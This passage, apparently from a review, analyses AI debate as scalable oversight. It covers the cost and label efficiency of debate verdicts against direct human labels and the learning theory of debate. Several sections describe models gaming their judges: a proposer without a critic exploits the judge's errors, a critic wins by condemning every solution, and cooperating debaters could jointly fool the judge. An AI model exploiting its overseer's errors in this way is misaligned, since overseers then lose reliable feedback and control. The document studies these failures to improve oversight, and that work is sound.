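Direct labelling would have meant reading the stories, which debate is supposed to spare the judge, but one reading can serve several questions. The stories that Michael and colleagues used averaged 27,700 characters, or perhaps 20 minutes of reading, and a QuALITY text has about nine hard questions. That's a little over two minutes of reading per question, plus the time to answer it. A debate verdict took about nine minutes in the study by Khan and colleagues, and each judge could take only one question per story. One careful reader might therefore have labelled the questions faster than a judge could read debates about them, though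 QuALITY's own answer key combined the responses of four to six people per question.

The two methods are closer in cost. At the $5.40 a verdict that Khan and colleagues paid, 1,611 verdicts would cost about $8,700. At QuALITY's $9.10 a question, 1,252 answers would cost about $11,400. Neither price fits exactly, because the $5.40 leaves out the two weeks of training and selecting judges and the people who wrote some of the debates, while the $9.10 also paid for writing the questions.

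Direct labels can train a model to answer questions, but they don't show which of two speeches for the same answer is better. Arnesen and colleagues needed judgments of speeches because they were training a debater. If the aim is a model that answers correctly, though, direct labels are the natural alternative to debate.

### When reusing the judge pays off

The 1,611 human verdicts were needed only once, to train the judge. Direct labelling needs another human judgment for every new question, while the trained judge needs only computation. If its verdicts were as good as direct labels, using the judge would take fewer human judgments than direct labelling for any set of more than 1,611 questions, and more than 80% fewer for 10,000 questions.

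The judge may need maintenance, however. Suppose people have to give $c$ fresh verdicts for every new question, to keep the judge up to date with the debaters. The break-even point is then

$$n = \frac{1{,}611}{1-c}.$$

With one fresh verdict for every five questions, the break-even point moves to about 2,000 questions, and with one for every question, the judge never breaks even. No experiment has measured $c$. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers usually collect human labels before training starts, so the labels become less representative of the model's current outputs as training goes on.

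None of this saving is specific to debate. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model also learns from a limited number of human ratings and then scores many more outputs. The New York University judge did the same for consultancies, where there was no opponent. Debate adds a saving of its own only if it makes each verdict more accurate, or if a judge can learn to assess debates from fewer examples than it would need for answers alone. Nobody has tested the second possibility, but the number of judgments the first would save can be roughly estimated.

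### What a more accurate verdict is worth

A standard rule for noisy labels gives the price when errors are random. Write the two possible answers to a question as $+1$ and $-1$, and call the correct one $y$. If a label is wrong with probability $e$, its average value is

$$(1-e)\,y + e\,(-y) = (1-2e)\,y.$$

Errors shrink the signal by a factor of $1-2e$ but leave the scatter from one example to the next about the same. Since averaging over $n$ examples reduces scatter only by $\sqrt{n}$, a learner needs about

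$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many noisy labels as perfect ones. The rule is a good approximation when each example teaches the model only a little, so that it needs many of them even if they are all correct.

This also gives a break-even price. If a perfect label costs $k$ and a verdict costs $v$, verdicts are the better buy when

$$v < (1-2e)^2\,k.$$

| Who judged what | Accuracy | Verdicts equal to one perfect label | Break-even price if a perfect label costs $1 |
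|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, single consultancy (Arnesen) | 68% | 7.7 | $0.13 |
| Judge model, double consultancy (Arnesen) | 75% | 4.0 | $0.25 |
| Judge model, debate (Arnesen) | 77% | 3.4 | $0.29 |
| People, consultancy between people (Michael) | 74% | 4.3 | $0.23 |
| People, debate between people (Michael) | 84% | 2.2 | $0.46 |
| People, consultancy by GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | 78% | 3.2 | $0.31 |
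| People, debate by GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | 88% | 1.7 | $0.58 |

Debate's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. With the New York University judge, debate needs 56% fewer verdicts than single consultancy, but only 14% fewer than double consultancy. The 14% figure is the better estimate of what an opponent adds, and it is based on a two-point difference in accuracy.

At the prices given earlier, debate with human judges on this task almost exactly breaks even with paying people to read the story. A debate verdict that costs $5.40 and is right 88% of the time is worth buying if a perfect label costs more than about $9.35, and QuALITY's labels cost $9.10 each. A consultancy verdict at the same price is worth buying only if a perfect label costs more than about $17, so debate roughly halves the effective price of human supervision compared with consultancy.

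The rule also changes the break-even point for reusing the New York University judge. At 77% accuracy, its verdicts on 1,252 questions are worth about 365 perfect labels. If a human verdict and a perfect label cost the same, the judge breaks even after about 5,500 questions with debate, 6,400 with double consultancy and 12,400 with single consultancy. QuALITY would have run out of questions long before then, though they may be easy to find in mathematics or programming.

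The comparison with direct labels doesn't matter when nobody can produce a reliable label. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but withheld it from debate training, on the grounds that a developer who had the answers would just use them. Without reliable labels, even a poor verdict is better than none, and debate should instead be compared with human feedback without debate and with no training at all.

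### Errors that more verdicts can't fix

The rule assumes that a judge's errors are random. One judge might be wrong on a random 23% of questions, while another is always wrong on a recognisable 23%, such as questions where the wrong answer comes with a confident quotation. Both are right 77% of the time. A model that learns from enough of the first judge's verdicts can become almost perfectly accurate, because the random errors cancel out. A model that learns from the second judge can also recognise the questions that judge gets wrong, so it learns to answer them wrongly, and more verdicts reinforce the mistake.

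Real judges seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the mistakes in debates between people to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after switching sides. These categories can overlap, but neither kind of mistake is purely random. For example, a passage that one honest debater overlooks is probably easy for another to overlook.

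Repeated votes by the same judge also add less information than independent votes would. If the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the study by Khan and colleagues had made independent errors on each vote, a majority of three would have raised its 76% accuracy by more than nine points, instead of four. For the same reason, the 16 verdicts per question at New York University can't count as 16 independent labels, especially since most of them were also based on shared speeches.

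A judge may also make errors more often on correct solutions than on wrong ones, or the reverse. If it accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones, as in the previous section, the signal is $a-b$ instead of $1-2e$, and one perfect label is worth about $1/(a-b)^2$ verdicts. For example, a judge that accepts everything when 70% of the solutions are correct has an error rate of 30%, so the simple rule would count about six of its verdicts as equal to one perfect label. But $a-b$ is zero for this judge, so no number of its verdicts could replace a perfect label.

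This correction can work in debate's favor, because the judges that benefited in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. With the Gemini models, roughly 37% of solutions were wrong, and the share of those that the judge accepted fell from about half to less than a quarter. If it accepted, say, 95% of the correct solutions throughout, the number of verdicts needed to equal one perfect label would have fallen from about 4.7 to 1.9. That's a much larger saving than in the New York University figures, but it comes from a critic with no training or reward for winning.

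### Training changes the error rate

Judge accuracy also changes during training, so an estimate made at the start of the number of verdicts equal to one perfect label may soon be wrong. At New York University, accuracy rose by four points. If it rose from about 75% to 79%, that number fell from 4.0 to 3.0.

Judge hacking has the opposite effect, and it can be far larger. In the previous section's made-up example, a proposer with no critic reduced $a-b$ from 0.50 to 0.02, which raises the number of verdicts equivalent to one perfect label from 4 to 2,500. The rule also assumes that the judge's errors are accidental, but the proposer has learned to cause them, so even 2,500 verdicts wouldn't be enough.

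Kenton and colleagues found that adding a critic slowed this decline. That may be debate's most valuable contribution to label efficiency, because a judge that stays accurate for longer can provide rewards for more training before people have to step in. But their judge used no human verdicts, so the experiment can't show how many debate would save.

Developers would also need people to check whether the judge had drifted. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on auditing model outputs, sets out the cost of such a check. To estimate a model's accuracy $\theta$ with variance $\tau^2$ by labelling a random sample, people need to provide

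$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\tau^2}$$

labels. For a model that is right half the time and a standard error of two points, that's 625. The alternative is to let a judge model score a very large sample, and to use human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. If the judge errs equally often on correct and wrong answers, the number of labels in this example becomes

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2\,\tau^2}.$$

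A judge that is right 90% of the time reduces the number of labels needed to about 350. At 77% accuracy the number rises to about 1,500, which is more than people would need if they ignored the judge and checked the answers themselves. The judge saves labels only if its accuracy is above about 85%. Both calculations leave out the work of finding enough correct and wrong answers to test the judge on. They concern measurement, not training, but they suggest that monitoring a judge as inaccurate as the one at New York University would take many labels.

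### Quantity against quality

The closest work on matched budgets doesn't involve debate. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between a few correct labels and many weak ones produced by a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They priced a correct label at an imaginary $1 and a weak one at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the weak labels, then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three datasets of questions about everyday situations.

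| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

The best plan was to buy only weak labels on a very small budget, only correct labels on a large one, and a mixture in between. At $257, the best mixture works out at roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with the money split about evenly between the two. Changing the price of weak labels made little difference to this pattern.

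Mallen and Belrose also tested weak labels that were 70.2% accurate on MMLU, a set of exam questions. GPT-4o-mini did well after training on only 16 correct labels, and the researchers found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it. The simple rule doesn't predict this result, because it implies that weak labels at a tenth of the price should be the better buy at every budget if they are more than about 66% accurate. The rule probably fails here because a capable model already knows most of the answers and only has to learn what the task is. A few correct examples can show it the task, while the errors in weak labels can teach it something else.

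If this carries over to debate, cheap verdicts are most useful to a developer who can afford very few expert answers. Stronger models would shift the balance further towards quality. But the tasks were yes-or-no classifications of a kind common in language models' earlier training, and a model that had to learn a new skill might need far more labels. The budgets also left out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that produced the weak ones. That's reasonable if the weak labels stand in for hurried human work, but a fair test of debate would have to include the judge's training in the budget.

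The 2025 paper *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* makes labels easier to obtain in another way. Each expert says only whether an item belongs to the one class they know. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a case isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. With four equally likely options, ruling one out gives about 0.42 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for the full answer, so it takes at least five such labels to match one complete label. But unlike a debate verdict, these labels don't depend on how persuasive anyone is.

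### Critics that help human raters

Other researchers have given model-written critiques to people instead of to judge models. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, though the critics sometimes invented problems. This is good evidence that a critic can improve a human rating, but it doesn't show that an equally good model can be trained on fewer ratings. Reading and checking the critiques also takes time.

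*ACT as Human* (2025) comes nearer to measuring label efficiency. One model labels a dataset, a critic picks out the labels that look wrong, and people check only those. If the first model is right 80% of the time and the critic is perfect, people need to check 20% of the items. When GPT-4o criticised its own labels, this ideal budget wasn't quite enough. The critic missed some errors, and models trained on the data did slightly worse. Adding a 10% buffer almost closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

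The result is a curve of final accuracy against human effort, which the debate experiments lack. But this critic's task is easier, because it directs people where to look and they supply the label themselves. In debate training, the people (or the judge model standing in for them) can't easily find the answer on their own, so a misleading critic can do more damage.

### No matched comparison

None of the training experiments gave debate and direct labelling the same amount of human judging, and no such comparison using debaters trained to win appears to have been published. This is partly because researchers set out to test something else. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) says the earlier debate experiments broadly compared judges' accuracy under debate with their accuracy under consultancy. That comparison shows whether an opponent helps the judge, not whether debate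 uses the judge's time better than direct labelling would.

The experiments by Lang and colleagues and the scam-video study by Wang and colleagues come close to answering this question. Both suggest that debate improves results a little when the set of labels is fixed. But neither group trained its debaters to win, or reduced the number of labels to see whether debate could make up for the missing ones.

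Kenton and colleagues had most of what they needed to test whether debate takes fewer human judgments than direct labelling. They trained one model on the answers to only a fifth of their problems, and another by debate on the full set. If the debate-trained model was more accurate, then debate without labels was more effective than training on labels for 20% of the problems. They don't compare the two models in their discussion. Even that comparison would count only answer-key labels, leaving out any human judgments that went into the ready-made judge.

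### An experiment that would settle it

The task should have answers that experts can supply at a known cost, and that ordinary judges can't work out alone. It should not depend on a hidden text. Researchers would buy three kinds of human judgment with equal amounts of money:

- expert answers, to train the model directly
- verdicts on solutions without a critic, to train a judge for ordinary reinforcement learning
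- verdicts on debates, to train a judge for debate training.

Researchers would repeat this at, say, $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $8,000, with at least three training runs at each level, and measure the proposer's accuracy on new problems. The budget would have to cover everything that uses a person or a known answer, including training the human judges, choosing word limits and any checks during the run. They would decide in advance when to stop training, because picking the best stopping point afterwards requires known answers.

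The main result would be how much money each method needs to reach the same accuracy. If debate needs $2,000 to match ordinary feedback at $4,000, it has halved the cost of human supervision. If expert answers reach that accuracy for $500, developers should use debate only where they can't get experts.

The experiment would not be very expensive by the standards of the field. The smaller budgets can reuse part of the largest one, so the human work comes to about $24,000. The 36 runs would add $9,000 at the $250 a run that Wells and colleagues estimated, though harder problems and larger models could make the runs several times more expensive. At least once during each run with a trained judge, people should judge a sample of the newest outputs and retrain the judge on their verdicts. Otherwise the experiment would leave out the cost of keeping the judge up to date, which may be the largest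 cost.

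## What learning theory predicts and what the experiments measured

Most of the theory of debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides and play perfectly, and examines which questions the judge can then settle and how much checking that takes. A paper from November 2026 instead studies how many mistakes debaters make while still learning what the judge accepts, which is closer to what happens in a training run.

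### Perfect players

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check.

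One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, so she might claim 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 above, which is one too many. Bob picks the false half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which takes about seven splits. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits are enough.

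But Bob has to pick the false half at every split. If he is right 95% of the time at each split, he gets 30 in a row right only 21% of the time, so long debates need debaters who almost never make a mistake.

The theorem is about perfect players, so no experiment can refute it, but it suggests that judges should become more accurate as debaters get closer to perfect play. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found this trend on the hidden-text task. Kenton and colleagues found little or no such trend in 2024 when the judge could see the whole problem. Their case is more relevant to the theorem, because the theorem's judge has all the facts and lacks only the ability to work out the answer.

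The theorem also implies that extra rounds should let the judge settle harder questions, but in most of the experiments they made little difference. The New York University judge was as accurate after one turn as after two, and the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* almost always reached the same verdict without the rebuttals. Unlike Alice and Bob, however, these debaters didn't have to narrow the dispute at each turn, so the results are better evidence about the rules of the debates than about the theorem. The best support for longer debates comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found that a rebuttal helped once they had made the judge too weak to solve the problems itself.

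### How little the judge has to check

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts how many human judgments a debate needs. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a long argument, including steps that depend on human judgment. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and a person judges only that step, so the number of judgments stays constant however long the argument is. Honest debaters also need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

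People don't always agree, so the group extended the protocol to uncertain judgments. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. It has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate.

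The number of ratings now depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to each judgment. If shifting the probability of every judgment by a small amount $\delta$ can shift the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$, the protocol needs a number of ratings proportional to $K^2$. This number still does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be large. With the constants printed in the paper, one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings even when $K=1$. The group also checked a version of the proof by computer, with different constants. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows and should not be used to plan how many to collect.

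Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of the transcript the judge has to read. They treat the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

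bits: enough to find out which gate Bob named, plus the gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates that is about 23 bits. The number can't be much lower, because if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, some debates force the judge to read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits.

Both papers assume that the judge is right about whatever it checks. The 2023 paper also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. The 2026 paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and lists tests with real language models as an open problem.

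The training experiments don't provide those tests. Their judges gave one verdict on a whole transcript, and no rule made the debaters reduce the dispute to a single step. Kenton and colleagues came closest. In one of their critic prompts, they asked for the single error that changes the outcome, but their judge still had to decide whether the final answer was correct. They point out that a judge who accepts that a step is flawed may still have to solve the problem alone, since a flawed solution can end in the right answer. This removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

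A few results fit the idea that a judge needs to see very little. The human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues revealed very little of the story, yet their judges were usually right. One critique was usually as good as a longer exchange, as these protocols would lead one to expect, since Bob makes only one challenge. However, nobody has measured how accuracy changes with the amount a judge reads.

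There is a further gap between these results and the cost of training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues equate the training cost in human judgments with the number of queries the judge makes. That holds for a single debate, but a training run needs many:

$$\text{human judgments} = \text{debates} \times \text{judgments per debate}.$$

The theorems limit the number of judgments per transcript but don't address the number of transcripts. The New York University experiment used about 20,000 transcripts, with one model verdict for each, which is the minimum.

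### Does self-play settle down?

Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would find the perfect strategies, but they noted that it could fail if the debaters learned to be honest, forgot how to defend against dishonesty, and then lost to an opponent that happened to start lying again.

Game theorists study this kind of problem with the idea of regret. A player's regret is the difference between what it won and what it would have won by making the best single choice in every round. Let $u(x,y)$ be the proposer's reward when it argues $x$ and the critic replies $y$. After $T$ rounds, the proposer's regret is

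$$R_T = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x,y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t,y_t).$$

A no-regret method is one that makes $R_T/T$ shrink towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Suppose both players have brought their average regret down to $\varepsilon$, and the proposer's average reward so far is $\bar v$. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the mixtures of everything the proposer and the critic have argued so far. Then

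$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \le \bar v + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \min_y u(\bar x,y) \ge \bar v - \varepsilon.$$

If both players use these mixtures, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, so their average play is close to an equilibrium.

The difficulty with debate is the number of possible arguments. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each player has an optimisation oracle, a procedure that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has said so far. An opponent can predict exact best responses, so a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks the best answer to the opponent's past moves is easy to beat. Adding random noise to the rewards before the oracle chooses makes the player unpredictable, and regret then grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of possible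 arguments.

For arguments of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, $\ln N$ is about 693. Getting average regret down to 0.05 would take around 280,000 rounds, ignoring the constant in the bound. The oracle searches the judge's reactions to every possible argument, but the theory counts each search as one step, so the number of rounds is not the number of verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. They added noise to the scores the debaters saw, let the debaters choose their words with some randomness, or did both. All three versions increased the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination's increase was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. Noise may therefore help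 a debate, but the experiment involved no training and at most five rounds per debate, so it doesn't test whether play approaches an equilibrium.

The cross-play test by Kenton and colleagues is better evidence. It showed no clear cycling, which is consistent with the hope that self-play settles down. But the theorem is about the average of all past play, while developers would use the final model. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can cycle through the three moves forever and still play each one equally often on average. The observed stability is therefore more than the theorem guarantees, and may have other causes, such as the low learning rate.

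An equilibrium also depends on the judge. Wells and colleagues trained a critic that exploited its judge, winning by condemning every solution. The theorem would allow play to settle on that strategy, because it guarantees that neither player can win more by changing strategy, whether or not their claims are true. Judge hacking contradicts the hope that honesty is the best way to win, but not the result about regret.

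### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop the assumption that debaters already know the judge. They treat debate as online learning, in which questions arrive one at a time and the learner has to answer each before seeing any feedback on it. One round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, with two possible answers.
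2. The proposer chooses an answer.
3. The proposer and the critic take turns making arguments.
4. The judge decides which answer the arguments support, and the debaters see the verdict.
5. If the proposer's answer was wrong, it counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters.

The debaters know only that the judge belongs to a class of possible judges. Each judge in the class is reliable, meaning that a proposer who knows the judge can always find arguments for the right answer that no critic can overturn. The debaters have to work out which judge they face using only its verdicts on the arguments they try.

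The group first considers debaters that cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. The number they need to make depends on the debate learning dimension, $d$, which is defined by a game between the debaters and an environment that doesn't have to fix a judge in advance. In each round, the environment can give any verdict that is consistent with the earlier ones for at least one judge in the class. At the end, it picks the remaining judge under which the debaters made the most mistakes. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the environment can force. Lechner and colleagues prove that the best deterministic strategy makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many questions arrive, and that no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

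This example uses a construction from their paper with $d = 3$. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and there are 12 possible arguments. Exactly one of them convinces the judge if the answer is yes, and none does if the answer is no. The debaters can try two arguments per round.

They need six rounds to try all 12, after which they know the answer. If they alternate between yes and no during those rounds, they make at most three mistakes.

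### The cost of a wrong verdict

Now suppose the judge may fail to recognise the convincing argument up to two times. A "no" verdict no longer rules out the two arguments just tried, so the debaters have to try each argument three times. That takes 18 rounds and up to nine mistakes. In general, if the judge can fail $k$ times, the best guarantee is at most $d(k+1)$ mistakes.

An ordinary online learner sees a label giving the correct answer after each round. If up to two labels may be "no" when the correct answer is "yes", three labels are enough to determine the answer, because a "yes" label is always correct and three "no" labels cannot all be wrong. The learner makes at most two mistakes if it alternates its answers.

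| Possible wrong verdicts or labels | Debate, 12 arguments ($d=3$) | Debate, 120 arguments ($d=30$) | Ordinary online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 mistakes | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 2 |
| 10 | 33 | 330 | 6 |

Debate does so much worse because most of its verdicts carry little information. A "no" can mean that the answer is no, or just that the debaters haven't found the right argument, whereas an ordinary label is informative whatever arguments people have found. A single "yes" would settle the question, but if an error hides it, the debaters have to search again from the beginning.

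Lechner and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen for any $d$. There are classes of judges for which $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. In ordinary online learning, the corresponding bound is

$$k + O\!\left(\sqrt{kL} + L\right),$$

where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension, which plays the role of $d$. When there are many wrong labels, each one adds only about one mistake, however complicated the problem is.

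The damage from wrong verdicts is also limited. The group describes a method that runs $4k$ copies of the best learner and answers by majority vote. Each verdict goes to one randomly chosen copy, so a wrong one can affect only that copy. The method makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average for any class of judges.

A second example in the paper shows how wrong verdicts add to the effect of poor arguments. When the debaters choose their arguments at random, the verdict is right three times out of four, so they can soon identify the right answer by taking a majority. If a random third of the verdicts are then corrupted to always favor the wrong answer, only $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{1}{2}$ of all verdicts are right, and they no longer carry any information. An ordinary learner could cope with the same corruption, because two thirds of its labels would still be right.

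For real judges, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The New York University judge was wrong on about 23% of debates. At that rate, it would give 288 wrong verdicts on 1,252 questions. Even with $d=1$, the upper bound allows about 4,600 mistakes, more than three times the number of questions. Training could still succeed, because the bound covers errors in the most damaging places, and random errors do much less harm.

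In the long debates that Wells and colleagues ran, the proposer improved while the verdicts got worse. This is compatible with the theory, although it seems to contradict it. The theorem shows only that wrong verdicts can do great damage for some classes of judges, and general harshness towards solutions is a fairly harmless kind of error.

The baseline that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic fits the warning better, since the proposer learned to exploit the judge's errors and lost accuracy. However, those errors rewarded bad arguments, whereas in the theorem an error hides the argument that would have settled the question.

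*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites another theoretical result closer to this kind of hacking. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied panel of judges may reduce this risk.

### Opponents or partners

Lechner and colleagues also argue that debaters may learn better as partners than as opponents. In their main example, one special question comes up repeatedly, and the judge answers it correctly whatever the debaters argue. The correct answer to every other question is no, but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will withstand the critic. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, on the special question, while opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can keep getting half the answers wrong indefinitely.

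On the other questions, no strategy can stop the critic from winning half the time in the worst case, so a proposer can also guess at random on the special question without making its worst case any worse. If it instead remembered the last verdict on that question, it would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake there. The proof shows only that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee that opposed debaters learn. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that learning is impossible for them in such cases.

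Another example is how to reward the critic. No critic can refute a true claim that is well defended, so if researchers rate critics by the number of debates they lose in the worst case, every critic gets the same rating, even one that always helps the proposer. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer may never learn that it is wrong from such a critic. Lechner and colleagues recommend judging critics by regret, which doesn't count debates that no critic could have won. In their example, this reduces the expected number of mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

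Reinforcement learning may already do something similar when it compares several critiques of the same solution, as in the Google DeepMind experiment. If the solution is irrefutable and the judge is reliable, all the critiques get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. If the judge is unreliable, an abusive critique can still get a higher reward than an honest one, and measuring regret instead of losses wouldn't prevent that.

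None of the training experiments tested cooperation as the theory defines it. Reedi and colleagues came closest when they evolved pairs of prompts to be correct, but they based the rewards on an answer key, which the debaters in the theory never see.

It is also unclear how a developer would train cooperating debaters. Their shared goal is to make few mistakes, but nobody can reward them for that without knowing the correct answers. If both earned a reward whenever the judge accepted the proposer's answer, they could do best by fooling the judge together. Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents because developers can't assume that a model wants to help the judge. The theory measures how much this opposition slows learning, but leaves out the protection it is supposed to provide.

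### Why one number of verdicts can't show a rate

A theory of label efficiency should predict how quickly accuracy rises with the number of human verdicts. Learning theory often gives curves of the form

$$\text{error} = a + \frac{c}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $n$ is the number of verdicts, $a$ is the error that remains however many there are, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest disappears. Depending on the assumptions, $\alpha$ is often 1/2 or 1.

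The New York University experiment gives one point on such a curve, an error of about 23% in debates after 1,611 human verdicts. Very different curves pass through that point. With $a=0.18$, $c=2$ and $\alpha=1/2$, four times as many verdicts would raise judge accuracy from about 77% to 79.5%. With $a=0.22$, $c=16$ and $\alpha=1$, they would raise it to only 77.8%. The gain would justify buying more verdicts in the first case but probably not in the second.

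The formula has three unknowns, so researchers would need to measure accuracy at three or more verdict counts to fit it, and at least one more to test the fit. They would also need more than 433 test questions, because with 433 the standard error of a single accuracy is about two points, and the two curves differ by less than that at 6,444 verdicts.

Accuracy at different stages of training can't replace these measurements, because the judge is based on the same number of human verdicts throughout. The comparison of two dataset sizes by Kenton and colleagues can't replace them either, because it varied the number of problems rather than the number of verdicts.

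The mistake bound is no easier to check, because it describes the best possible learner and nobody knows how to calculate the debate learning dimension for a language model and its judge. In theory, a learner with a finite debate learning dimension and a reliable judge eventually stops making mistakes. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the debate-trained model levelled off while it was still getting about a quarter of the validation problems wrong, so it would keep making mistakes on new problems. Unreliable verdicts explain only part of this, because the model trained on the answer key did only slightly better. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the limits of what this model could learn from this training.
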